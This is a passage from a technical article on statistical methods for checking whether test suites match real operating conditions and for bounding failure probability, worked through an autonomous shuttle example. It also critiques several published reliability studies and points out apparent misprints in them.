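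Their example uses the 32 conditions mentioned earlier and takes the prior mean from a small traffic model, in which 60% of driving is on highways and 65% is by day. Adverse weather affects 25% of highway driving and 37.5% of urban driving, and heavy traffic is more common at night. The researchers built the 1,600-scenario suite from the same model. Besides adverse weather and night driving, they gave extra weight to urban roads (1.3 times), heavy traffic (1.2 times) and low speeds (1.15 times).

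With a prior strength between 5 and 20, the total variation distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.00004. The researchers conclude that the overall mismatch is below 0.5% and that the suite is highly representative of real use.

### When the tests supply both sides of the comparison

The reported interval implies a surprisingly good match between the tests and real use, given that the suite's builders deliberately overweighted the hard conditions. The paper includes enough of the model to recalculate all 32 shares for both the test mix and the prior mean, and the distance between them is about 0.106. If real use followed the prior mean, more than a tenth of the tests would be in the wrong conditions, and the true distance would be 23 times the upper end of the reported interval.

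The likely explanation is in the third step. The method needs counts from real use, but the example gives no such counts apart from those of the suite. Suppose an analyst used the suite's own 1,600 counts to learn the profile. The posterior mean would then be a weighted average of the prior mean and the test mix, and its distance from the test mix would be

D = n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) × (distance between the test mix and the prior mean)

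where n₀ is the prior strength. The reported distances follow this pattern closely.

| Prior strength n₀ | Reported distance | n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) | Reported distance divided by this fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.365 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.00929 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.366 |

Three of the four values fit a single constant to within rounding. The exception is the value for a strength of 15, where the formula gives 0.0034. The paper's wording also fits this reading. According to the paper, with a stronger prior the posterior is influenced "less by the observed scenario frequencies" and moves away from the scenario suite. That description would be odd if the observed frequencies came from a separate log.

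This is still an inference from the published numbers, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do not state which counts they used. It also doesn't explain everything. The constant should equal the distance between the test mix and the prior mean. That distance is 0.106 according to the published tables, which would give an interval of 0.0003 to 0.0013. A uniform prior mean would give a constant of 0.21, which doesn't match either. Some input to the calculation must differ from what the paper describes.

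Test counts cannot stand in for operational counts in this formula. With 1,600 tests and a prior strength of at most 20, the distance cannot exceed 20/1,620, or about 0.012, no matter what the suite contains. A suite of 1,600 daytime drives on a clear highway in light, fast traffic would get a distance of about 0.011 and appear 99% representative. Doubling the number of tests would roughly halve the distance without making the tests any more like real use. An analyst could also reduce the distance by placing less confidence in the prior, because the posterior would then be closer to the test mix.

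The researchers also write that a scenario suite and an estimate of real use often come from the same limited data set, and that treating them as independent can hide biases they share. They say they plan to address this in later work.

The shuttle has a milder version of this problem. Its developer copied the test mix from the log, but the log records real trips, so it is a legitimate source for estimating the profile. The distance of zero is still not evidence of a good match, because the developer built the suite to produce it. If the log has too few wet nights by chance, so does the suite. A second log of 200 trips from the same route would typically be about 0.056 away from the first, even if the route had not changed.

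### Checking only the ends of the strength range

The last step of the method calculates the distance at the lowest and highest prior strengths, but the smallest distance may lie between them. As the strength rises, the posterior mean can pass close to the test mix and then move away again. This can happen even when the posterior mean moves steadily in one direction and the distance changes continuously with it, which are the reasons Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give for checking only the two extremes.

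In this example, two conditions have equal shares in the test mix, (0.5, 0.5). The log contains eight trips in one condition and two in the other. The prior has a mean of (0.1, 0.9) and a strength anywhere from 5 to 10.

| Prior strength | Posterior mean of the first condition | Distance from the test mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.5 + 8)/15 = 0.567 | 0.067 |
| 7.5 | (0.75 + 8)/17.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | (1 + 8)/20 = 0.45 | 0.05 |

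An analyst who checked only the ends would report an interval of 0.05 to 0.067, although one of the admissible priors gives a perfect match.

The error affects only the lower limit. As the strength rises, the posterior mean moves in a straight line from the shares in the log towards the prior mean. Its distance from a fixed point can't rise and then fall along that line, so the distance is largest at one end. The same holds for Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a range of prior means, the largest distance is at one of the corners of the range. An analyst who only wants to know the largest possible mismatch therefore needs to check only the extremes.

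Finding the smallest total variation distance takes little extra work. The distance can change direction only at a strength where the posterior mean of some condition equals its test share. For condition i, with kᵢ of the n logged trips and a prior mean of yᵢ, this happens at

n₀ = (n·wᵢ − kᵢ)/(yᵢ − wᵢ)

The formula gives a strength of 7.5 for either condition in the example. An analyst has to check at most one such strength per condition, plus the two ends. The shortcut causes no error in the published example because the reported distance rises steadily with the strength.

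### The sampling error that a posterior mean leaves out

A range of posterior means leaves out sampling error for a distance, just as it did for the wet-night share. The size of this error is easy to work out. In a log of n trips, the observed share of a condition differs from its true share p by a roughly normal error with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). On average, the absolute value of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, of its standard deviation. Adding these averages over all conditions and halving the total gives the average total variation distance between a log and the profile it came from. It is largest when all K conditions are equally common, where it equals

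√((K − 1)/(2πn)) ≈ 0.4·√((K − 1)/n)

*Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) gives this result for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. It also shows that when the number of conditions is fixed and the log is long, no other way of estimating the shares has a smaller worst-case average error.

For 32 equally common conditions and 1,600 logged trips, the average distance is 0.056. With the unequal shares in the published example, it is about 0.052, more than 11 times the upper end of the reported interval. Even if a suite matched real use perfectly, comparing it with a separate log of 1,600 trips would typically give a distance of around 0.05. A distance of 0.001 would be extremely unlikely, which is another reason to think the example did not use a separate log.

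To bring the average down to 0.01, a developer would need at most about 4,800 trips for four conditions and 49,000 for 32. In general, the number of observations needed grows with the number of categories and with the inverse square of the allowed error. Canonne gives simple proofs of this rule.

Sampling error also biases a measured distance upward. The distance adds up absolute differences, so positive and negative errors don't cancel as they would in an ordinary average. Even two samples from the same source almost always have a measured distance above zero. Sociologists have the same problem when they measure segregation, because their most common index, the dissimilarity index, is the total variation distance between two groups' distributions across schools or neighbourhoods.

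Allen, Burgess and colleagues (2014), in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation*, calculated the index when chance alone assigns 20 people to four units and a tenth of the people belong to a minority. The true index is zero, but the measured one averages 0.56. D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021) wrote software, *segregsmall*, to estimate segregation despite this bias.

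Allen and colleagues tested ways of removing the bias. The simplest is a bootstrap, in which the analyst generates new samples from the observed shares, measures how much the distance grows on average, and subtracts this amount from the original result. They warn that it works poorly when the groups are small and the true distance is close to zero, because the bias is largest there. For the shuttle, the observed distance between suite and log is 0 and the bootstrap samples would average about 0.04, so the corrected distance would be −0.04, which is impossible. The usual formulas for confidence intervals also fail near zero, because the distance is not normally distributed there even in large samples. A developer who has tried to match real use is likely to have a distance near zero.

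Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, designed a more accurate estimator for cases in which an analyst knows one distribution exactly and has only a sample from the other. A developer with a known test mix and a short log is in this position. With n observations, the estimator does at least as well as the ordinary calculation does with n·ln n. For 1,600 trips, that is roughly the accuracy of 11,800, leaving aside constant factors. The gain matters most when there are many conditions relative to the length of the log. However, the estimator still gives the developer a single number rather than an interval.

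### Four results for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's developer applies the published method correctly and learns the profile from the 200 logged trips, using a prior with a uniform mean and a strength of 5 to 20. The uniform mean is 0.35 away from the log, so the interval runs from 5/205 × 0.35 to 20/220 × 0.35.

| Calculation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Test mix against the log | 0 |
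| Test mix against the posterior means, strength 5 to 20 | 0.009 to 0.032 |
| Average distance between a log of 200 trips and its profile | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence limit for the distance between the log and the profile (Weissman bound) | 0.12 |

The prior-sensitivity interval is wider than a single number but is still misleading. Its upper end, 0.032, is below the average distance that sampling error alone would produce. Its lower end is above zero only because the uniform prior gives wet nights a far larger share than they have in the log. If the developer had chosen a prior mean equal to the shares in the log, both ends would be exactly zero, which would imply complete certainty from 200 trips.

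The Weissman bound is conservative, but the average of 0.04 is too low to serve as a limit because the actual error exceeds it in a large share of samples. A useful upper limit lies between the two.

### An interval that includes sampling error

The developer can find this limit by working with whole posterior distributions instead of their means:

1. Use a log of real trips to learn the profile, never the counts of the test suite.
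2. Choose a set of priors, including several strengths and, if the prior mean is uncertain, several means.
3. For each prior, draw a large number of profiles, perhaps 10,000, from the posterior distribution.
4. Calculate the distance between the test mix and every profile drawn.
5. For each prior, find the range that contains the middle 95% of these distances. Report the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.

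Most statistical software can draw a profile from a Dirichlet distribution in one line of code. The analyst should try a grid of priors, not only the extremes, because the argument that the largest distance lies at a corner applies to posterior means and may not hold for these limits.

For the shuttle, with the same uniform prior mean and strengths from 5 to 20, the interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.10. Its upper end comes from the strongest prior and is three times that of the prior-sensitivity interval. By this result, up to one in ten of the shuttle's tests could be in the wrong conditions, even though the test mix and the log are identical.

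A lower limit above zero does not prove that the test mix differs from real use. A continuous posterior gives no probability to an exact match, so every profile drawn differs at least slightly from the test mix, and the differences add up over many conditions. Suppose a suite with 32 conditions, in the proportions of the published example, matched real use exactly, and the log held 1,600 trips. Under a weak prior, the profiles drawn would be about 0.07 away from the suite on average, and the interval would probably exclude the true distance of zero. The segregation index has the same upward bias. The upper limit can still support a claim that the mismatch is no worse than a certain amount.

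Developers who don't want to choose a prior can use a confidence limit instead. The distance from the test mix to the profile is at most the distance from the test mix to the log plus the distance from the log to the profile. The developer can calculate the first distance exactly, and the Weissman bound limits the second. For the shuttle, the limit on the total is 0 + 0.12 = 0.12. If the developer had doubled the share of wet-night tests to 4% and reduced the share of dry-day tests by the same amount, it would be 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14.

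The Weissman bound requires the developer to know how many conditions there are. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives an alternative that does not. Its main term is the sum of the square roots of the observed shares, divided by the square root of the number of observations. For the shuttle this term alone is 0.126, already above the Weissman bound, so the alternative is worth considering only when nobody can list the conditions in advance.

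Both kinds of limit depend on how finely the developer divides the conditions. Merging conditions can reduce the true distance but never increase it, because an excess in one may cancel a shortage in another. If the shuttle's developer distinguished only dry trips from wet ones, the 95% Weissman limit would fall from 0.12 to 0.096, but a suite with too many wet days and too few wet nights would look perfect. Dividing the trips more finely would reveal more kinds of mismatch but raise the limit. A developer comparing two suites, or two versions of one suite, therefore has to use the same list of conditions for both.

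## Estimating failure probability when the mix of conditions is uncertain

The shuttle's developer knows that up to one test in ten could be in the wrong condition, but not how much this affects the failure probability. To find out, the developer has to combine an uncertain profile with an uncertain failure probability for each condition.

### The two-stage model

Pietrantuono and colleagues do this with a two-stage Bayesian model, which extends a suggestion that Adams made in 1996. A Dirichlet distribution describes the profile, and the analyst updates it with the log. A separate Beta distribution describes the failure probability in each condition. The Beta distribution is the two-category case of the Dirichlet, and the two categories here are failure and success. If the prior for condition i is worth aᵢ imaginary failures and bᵢ imaginary successes, and the system then fails rᵢ of nᵢ tests,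 the expected failure probability in that condition is

(aᵢ + rᵢ)/(aᵢ + bᵢ + nᵢ)

Pietrantuono and colleagues set aᵢ and bᵢ to 1 when the analyst has no prior information. This gives a uniform prior, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing.

The expected overall failure probability is the familiar weighted sum, with each condition's expected share multiplied by its expected failure probability. To get an interval, the analyst needs the full distribution of that sum. The researchers derive it with integrals, but a short simulation gives the same answer:

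1. Draw one profile from the Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw one failure probability for each condition from its Beta distribution.
3. Multiply each failure probability by its condition's share and add the results.
4. Repeat these steps many times, perhaps 100,000.
5. Sort the totals and read off the quantiles. For example, 95% of the totals lie below the 95% upper limit.

The share of totals above a target is the probability that the system misses that target. Averaging (1 − θ)^M over all the totals θ gives the probability that the next M uses pass without a failure.

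The model assumes that results in one condition provide no information about any other. It also assumes that when the shares of the conditions change, the mix of situations within each condition stays the same.

### The same tests under three profiles

Pietrantuono and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented web service whose requests fall into five groups, or partitions. The service has handled 4,000 requests and failed on five. The researchers calculate the expected failure probability under three profiles, treating each as exactly known.

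| Partition | Requests | Failures | Expected failure probability | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 0.0099 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 0.0025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.0013 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0020 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 0.0025 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall | 4,000 | 5 | | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0036 |

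Profiles 1 and 2 differ only in the shares of partitions 1 and 3. Moving 30% of requests from the safest partition to the most dangerous one doubles the estimate.

The researchers then estimate the profile from the 4,000 requests, which gives an expected failure probability of 0.0025. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.0008, but uncertainty about the profile alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.00003. The failure probabilities under profiles 1 and 2 differ by about 75 times that amount. With this many requests, the analyst can ignore sampling error in the profile, but only if the requests are typical of future use. If they are not, the estimate will be wrong even though a long log makes it precise.

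Studies disagree about how much an error in the profile matters. According to the review by Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa found in 1994 that in 99.4% of the configurations studied, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Two later studies also found little effect. But Chen, Mathur and Rego found that the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile, and Cai and colleagues also found that inaccurate profiles affected the estimates. The results probably differ partly because the errors affected different conditions, although the studies also used different reliability models. In the table above, moving 10% of requests between partitions 2 and 5 changes almost nothing, while moving 10% from partition 3 to partition 1 raises the first estimate by a third.

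An analyst who learns that the profile differs from the test mix can correct for it. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for doing so even when every test passes. It considers discarding tests, running more tests and changing the weights. Suppose the shuttle's developer learned that wet nights make up 4% of trips instead of 2%. To match that share, the developer would have to discard 1,000 of the other tests or add 42 on wet nights. Changing the weights requires neither, but each of the 40 existing wet-night tests would then count twice as much.

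### How accident-free miles can raise the estimate

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) applies the same model to the probability of an accident per mile. In an invented example, five identical cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. Under the prior beliefs, condition 1 is the most dangerous, and condition 3 is the safest and most common.

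| Condition | Expected share before | Accident probability before | Miles driven | Expected share after | Accident probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0066 | 127 | 23% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0025 | 123 | 22% | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.0013 | 109 | 25% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0020 | 76 | 18% | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.0025 | 65 | 13% | 0.0021 |
| Overall | | 0.0023 | 500 | | 0.0025 |

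The accident probability falls in every condition, yet the overall estimate rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025. The cars drove a quarter of their miles in condition 1, so the model now expects that condition more than twice as often. (The paper's table contains a misprint. The second parameter of the updated Beta distribution for condition 1 should be 299 + 127 = 426 instead of 326, and only 426 gives the mean of 0.0047 printed beside it.)

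With the original profile, the accident-free miles would have lowered the estimate to about 0.0020. The new profile would have raised it to about 0.0031 if the accident probabilities had stayed the same.

A model that treats all miles alike doesn't account for the change in driving conditions. Popov compares such a model with one that distinguishes five conditions, starting both at a 41% probability that the accident rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles. After the 500 miles, this probability rises to 56% in the simpler model and falls to 36% in the five-condition model. Popov concludes that the simpler model can be too optimistic, and extends this criticism to conservative Bayesian inference.

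### Which miles can be used to learn the profile

Whether 0.0025 is the right estimate depends on why the cars drove so much in condition 1. If passengers requested those trips, the developer has learned that the service will be harder than expected, and the estimate should rise. If engineers sent the cars there to test them, the miles are not evidence of how often future passengers will travel in condition 1, so the profile should stay as it was and 0.0020 is the better estimate.

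Test miles driven in one condition can help estimate the accident probability in that condition, whoever chose the route, provided that they are typical of driving in it. They can help estimate the profile, meaning how often each condition occurs, only if the test conditions arose in the same way as they will in service. Public-road testing doesn't guarantee this, because a developer may keep to easy roads or look for difficult ones. Popov warns that many easy miles don't show that a car is ready for hard conditions.

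In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the operational profile of an image classifier from its existing data. They acknowledge that this estimate may be wrong in practice, because developers usually balance training data across categories so that the classifier performs well on all of them.

Pietrantuono and colleagues measured the resulting error on five real web services for processing text. They first ran 500 tests on each service, spread evenly over its partitions, and used the counts to estimate the profile and the failure probabilities. They then sent 2,500 requests that followed a different profile, and updated the estimates. For a service that splits text into sentences, the estimated failure probability fell from 0.090 to 0.042. A further 10,000 requests gave a value of 0.039.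 The average error over the five services fell from 0.024 to 0.005. Some of this improvement came from more data on failures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the profile.

Popov also proposes estimating each car's profile from its own miles while pooling accident data from all the cars. In the 500-mile example, the cars are identical, but the first drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and the third drove 45. With the pooled accident data, their expected accident probabilities would be about 0.0019 and 0.0026. The third car's is higher because it drives in harder conditions.

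### How much of the shuttle's uncertainty comes from the profile

The shuttle's developer can estimate the profile from the 200 logged trips and the failure probabilities from the 2,000 tests. The table uses a prior equivalent to one imaginary trip per condition for the profile and a uniform prior for each failure probability.

| Operating condition | Expected share | Tests, all passed | Expected failure probability | Contribution to the total |
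|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.593 | 1,200 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Dry night | 0.250 | 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Wet day | 0.132 | 260 | 0.0038 | 0.0005 |
| Wet night | 0.025 | 40 | 0.0238 | 0.0006 |
| Total | 1 | 2,000 | | 0.0021 |

The 95% upper limit is about 0.004, and there is a nearly 30% probability that the shuttle misses its target of 0.0025.

To decide whether to collect more trips or run more tests, the developer needs to know which uncertainty matters more. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into three parts. Write mᵢ for the expected share of condition i, μᵢ and vᵢ for the mean and variance of its failure probability, and A for the strength of the Dirichlet distribution (204 for the shuttle, from 200 logged trips and four imaginary ones). Each sum runs over all the conditions:

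- From the tests: the sum of mᵢ²vᵢ.
- From the profile: [the sum of mᵢμᵢ² − (the sum of mᵢμᵢ)²]/(A + 1).
- From both together: the sum of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)vᵢ, divided by A + 1.

For the shuttle, the tests account for 89% of the variance, the profile for 5% and the combination for 6%. Even an unlimited log would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.0011 to about 0.0010.

The profile's share of the uncertainty grows as conditions differ more in danger. Wet nights already look almost 30 times as dangerous as dry days only because the developer ran so few tests in them. If the shuttle had failed two of its 40 wet-night tests, the profile's share would be 24%, and a longer log would be much more useful.

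Dong and colleagues use a simpler formula that treats the shares as independent. The shares are in fact dependent because they sum to one, so a larger share for one condition means smaller shares for others. For the shuttle, the simpler formula overstates the profile's contribution to the uncertainty by about a quarter. If all conditions were equally dangerous, the profile would contribute no uncertainty, but the formula would still give a positive amount.

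Some developers leave out uncertainty about operating conditions. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety assessment of a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. They fit distributions to influences such as the car's speed and the type of vehicle cutting in, then treat the fitted values as exact because they generally have many samples. This is reasonable for common conditions, because the profile's part of the variance formula shrinks as the log grows. It is riskier to treat the values as exact for conditions that are rare even in a large data set and much more dangerous than the others.

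With little or no usage data, the profile can matter much more. Tunctürk and colleagues assessed a system in which three language models vote on which hazard statements apply to a chemical. With the share of chemicals with a single hazard statement fixed at 20%, their interval for the failure probability was 0.026 wide. When they let the share vary from 5% to 35%, it widened to 0.038. They chose that range as an illustration, and the interval leaves out sampling error.

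### Why finer categories make the same tests look worse

An expected failure probability of 0.0021 is surprisingly high for a shuttle that passed 2,000 tests. If the developer had not divided the tests by condition, a single uniform prior would have given 1/2,002, or about 0.0005. The 95% upper limit would have been 0.0015 instead of about 0.004, and the probability of missing the target would have been less than 1% instead of nearly 30%.

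The difference comes from the priors. With a uniform prior and no failures, the expected failure probability in condition i is 1/(nᵢ + 2). If the condition has the same share of the N tests as of real use, it contributes about

(nᵢ/N) × (1/nᵢ) = 1/N

After N tests without a failure, each condition, rare or common, adds about 1/N to the estimated failure probability, so K conditions add about K/N in total. With 2,000 such tests, the total is about 0.002 for four conditions and would be about 0.016 for 32 equally common ones.

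Each uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary failure. In the web-service example, five partitions add five imaginary failures to the five real ones, so the priors account for half of the estimate of 0.0025. Werling and colleagues use the same uniform prior for sensor failures at BMW. They also advise splitting the data when a common cause, such as a type of weather, affects several sensors, and each split adds another imaginary failure.

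The standard confidence bound does not have this problem. If the test mix matches real use, the shuttle's bound is 0.0015 however many conditions the developer distinguishes. The test results therefore give no reason to raise the estimate when the developer divides the conditions more finely.

Engineers who assess space launches have argued about a similar puzzle since the 1990s. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, considers a system that works only if both of its components work. In ten tests, one component fails once and the other never fails. The same tests give an expected system failure probability of 0.24 with a uniform prior for each component, but 0.17 with a single uniform prior for the whole system.

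Philipson (1996), in *The failure of Bayes system reliability inference*, called such inconsistencies a fundamental breakdown of the usual Bayesian method. Guarro replied that the two calculations start from different assumptions. Two uniform component priors imply a system prior that is far from uniform. When Guarro derived the system prior from the component priors, the two calculations nearly agreed.

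Guarro's explanation also fits the shuttle. Before any testing, the shuttle has a 0.25% chance of meeting its target under a single uniform prior, but only about a four-in-a-billion chance under four independent uniform priors, with the conditions weighted by their shares in the log. To meet the target, the shuttle must have a very low failure probability in all four conditions, and the priors treat these low probabilities as independent of one another. A developer who chose uniform priors to express ignorance has therefore assumed that the shuttle will almost certainly miss its target.

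This doesn't make 0.0005 the right answer. Popov points out that a model without separate conditions implies an extreme dependence between them, because every mile counts as evidence about every condition. For the shuttle, a pass on a dry day would be as much evidence about wet nights as a pass on a wet night. The model with independent priors makes the opposite assumption, that 1,960 passes in other conditions provide no evidence about wet nights. Neither assumption is plausible, because the four conditions share the same software and a single fault in it can cause failures in several of them.

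### Better priors

The simplest remedy is to divide a prior for the whole system among the conditions, so that the total number of imaginary failures stays the same. If the shuttle's developer gives each condition a quarter of an imaginary failure and three quarters of an imaginary success, the expected failure probability is about 0.0005 again. The whole distribution is also close to the one for undivided tests if the test mix matches the profile. But the prior for each condition is now much more optimistic. Each gives a 16% probability that the shuttle fails on fewer than one in 1,000 wet nights, where a uniform prior gives 0.1%. The developer would have to defend that belief with only 40 wet-night tests. Philipson (2008), in *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation*, gives a procedure for making the means and variances agree between two levels of a system, but says that the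 procedure can't remove the problem entirely.

Another option is to use evidence from similar systems. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reports that priors meant to express ignorance give pessimistic estimates when no failures have occurred, and that data from similar equipment often give more accurate ones. Suppose an earlier version of the shuttle's software failed one of 500 wet-night tests. If the developer counts those tests at half weight, the prior is equivalent to half a failure in 250 tests. The expected failure probability on wet nights then falls from 0.024 to 0.0017, and the overall estimate from 0.0021 to 0.0015. But the half weight is a judgement about how much the software has changed, and there are too few new tests to check it.

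Hierarchical priors are a compromise between treating conditions as unrelated and treating them as identical. The analyst assumes that the failure probabilities come from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread from all the conditions together. The estimate for a condition with few tests then also uses results from the others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits this sharing to related tasks. Results on Python code inform the estimate for C++ code, but results on legal questions don't. The method also uses a set of priors instead of one and weights the tasks by an operational profile. According to the paper, HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical method for language models, doesn't model the profile explicitly.

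Tunctürk and colleagues used this approach for their chemical-hazard system, and their results show how failures in one condition can raise the estimate for another. Two of the models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each read single-statement chemicals 20 times without a failure. Separate uniform priors would have given them identical estimates for these chemicals. But Qwen failed 30 of 70 runs on chemicals with several statements, and GPT-5-mini failed none. The upper end of the interval for single-statement chemicals was therefore higher for Qwen (0.137) than for GPT-5-mini (0.076). This adjustment is appropriate if the same weakness can cause failures in both conditions.

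The method works less well when no condition has produced a failure. An analyst can learn how similar the conditions are only by comparing their failure rates, and a clean record leaves little to compare. GPT-5-mini passed all 90 of its runs, yet its interval for single-statement chemicals extends from 0.001 to 0.076, depending on which prior in the set the analyst uses. The shuttle has a clean record too, so under a hierarchical prior its wet-night estimate would depend largely on assumptions about how similar the conditions are.

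A developer who can't justify a full hierarchical prior may still be able to defend a limit on how much the failure probability differs between conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for a vehicle that drives in the same city in winter and summer, linking the two failure probabilities through constraints based on evidence such as weather records, traffic measurements and expert judgements of difficulty. The shuttle's developer might be able to argue that wet nights are at most ten times as dangerous as dry days. With an expected failure probability of 0.0008 on dry days, this would suggest a limit of about 0.008 for wet nights, a third of the estimate from the uniform prior.

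## Worst-case failure bounds when test and operational conditions differ

The shuttle's 40 wet-night tests are too few to show which of these priors is right, but a worst-case bound doesn't require choosing one. It is the highest failure probability compatible with the test results and with what the developer knows about the profile.

### How much a mismatch can add

As before, wᵢ is the share of condition i in the test mix and pᵢ is its share in real use. The failure probability in use exceeds the failure probability under the test mix by

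(p₁ − w₁)θ₁ + (p₂ − w₂)θ₂ + … + (p_K − w_K)θ_K

Only conditions that are more common in real use than in the tests can increase this sum. Their excess shares add up to the total variation distance, and no θᵢ can be above 1, so the increase is at most this distance. The increase equals this distance when the system always fails in those conditions and never fails in the others.

For a system that rarely fails, this limit is too weak to be useful. A distance of 0.01 allows the failure probability to increase by up to 0.01, which is four times the shuttle's target of 0.0025. The distance for the shuttle could be as high as 0.10. The limit improves if the developer can show that the failure probabilities under any two conditions differ by at most r, because the increase is then at most r times the distance. With a distance of 0.10, r would have to be 0.01 or less to guarantee an increase of at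 most 0.001.

A second limit uses ratios instead of differences. Each term pᵢθᵢ equals (pᵢ/wᵢ) × wᵢθᵢ, so the failure probability in use is at most the failure probability under the test mix multiplied by the largest ratio pᵢ/wᵢ. If wet nights make up 5% of the shuttle's trips instead of 2%, and dry days 57% instead of 60%, the largest ratio is 2.5 and the 95% bound rises from 0.0015 to 0.0037. The first limit would instead add the distance between the two mixes, 0.03, giving 0.0315.

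The ratio works better for rare failures because it multiplies the failure probability measured in testing, which is small. For a system that fails 30% of its tests, a ratio of 2.5 would allow a failure probability of up to 75% in real use, while a distance of 0.03 would allow only 33%. The ratio is also infinite if the tests leave out a condition that occurs in real use.

### The bound for a clean test record

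Bishop and Povyakalo derived a confidence bound for systems that pass every test but will operate under a different profile. They start from the inequality behind the standard bound. At confidence 1 − α, a clean record implies that

n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + n_Kθ_K ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget. A failure probability of θᵢ in condition i uses up nᵢθᵢ of the budget and adds pᵢθᵢ to the failure probability in use, so each unit of budget adds pᵢ/nᵢ. The worst case spends the whole budget on the condition where this ratio is highest:

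θ ≤ (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If the test mix matches the profile, every ratio is 1/N and the result is the standard bound. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest value of operational share divided by test share, whatever the confidence level. If that value is 2.5, the effect is the same as reducing the shuttle's 2,000 tests to 800. This gives a formal reason for discarding surplus tests, which Miller and colleagues had suggested without giving one.

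The worst case assumes a failure probability of ln(1/α)/nᵢ in a single condition. A probability can't exceed 1, so this requires at least three tests in that condition at 95% confidence, or five at 99%. With fewer tests, the formula is still safe but too pessimistic. The true worst case then sets that condition's failure probability to 1 and assigns the remaining budget to the condition with the next-highest ratio.

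Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests, split across five conditions as 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. They suppose that any one condition's share could be up to 0.1 higher in real use than in the tests.

| Tests | Profile | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 as run | Same as the test mix | 0.0010 |
| 3,000 as run | One share up to 0.1 higher | 0.040 |
| 300 extra in the rarest condition | One share up to 0.1 higher | 0.0023 |
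| 300 extra in every condition | One share up to 0.1 higher | 0.0010 |

In the second row, the worst case occurs when the share of the condition with only six tests rises from 0.002 to 0.102, a factor of 51. The formula gives 0.051, but the exact value is 0.040. They differ because the formula replaces 1 − q with e^(−q), which is less accurate for large failure probabilities. With 300 extra tests in that condition, the worst case moves to the condition with 234 tests. The paper's table gives 0.0022 for this row, apparently a misprint, since the formula gives 0.0023 and the text gives the increase as a factor of 2.3. Extra tests in all five conditions restore the original bound but make the test programme 50% longer.

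An earlier formula by Ehrenberger uses the average of the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by operational share, instead of the largest. An average hides one badly tested condition among several well-tested ones. In the second row it gives a bound of about 0.006, less than a sixth of the true value. (Bishop and Povyakalo report 0.0021, which seems to leave out the factor ln(1/α).)

The same reasoning applies to systems that run continuously. If nᵢ is the number of failure-free hours in condition i, the formula bounds the failure rate per hour, and in this case it is exact.

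### The shuttle's worst case

The wet-night share of trips could be as high as 0.050, based on the Clopper-Pearson limits for the shuttle's log. With 40 wet-night tests, the bound is 0.050/40 × ln(20), or 0.0037, well above the target of 0.0025. The exact calculation gives 0.0036. No other condition matters as much, because wet days would have to make up a third of all trips, or dry nights nearly two thirds, to have a higher ratio of trip share to tests, and the log practically rules out both.

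This result combines two limits, and either could be wrong. The bound from the tests has a 5% error rate. The upper limit for the wet-night share has a 2.5% error rate, because a two-sided 95% interval divides its error between its two ends. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum, 7.5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The developer can claim a bound of 0.0037 with 92.5% joint confidence. To claim 95% confidence, the developer could allow each limit a 2.5% error rate, which raises the bound to 0.0046.

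| What the developer assumes about the profile | Bound on the failure probability | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the test mix | 0.0015 | 95% |
| Wet-night share at most 0.050 | 0.0037 | 92.5% |
| Same limit, 2.5% error rate for the tests | 0.0046 | 95% |
| Weissman bound, applied through the largest ratio | 0.010 | 90% |
| Weissman bound, added as a distance | 0.12 | 90% |

The last two rows use the same information about the profile, but the distance gives a bound 12 times as high.

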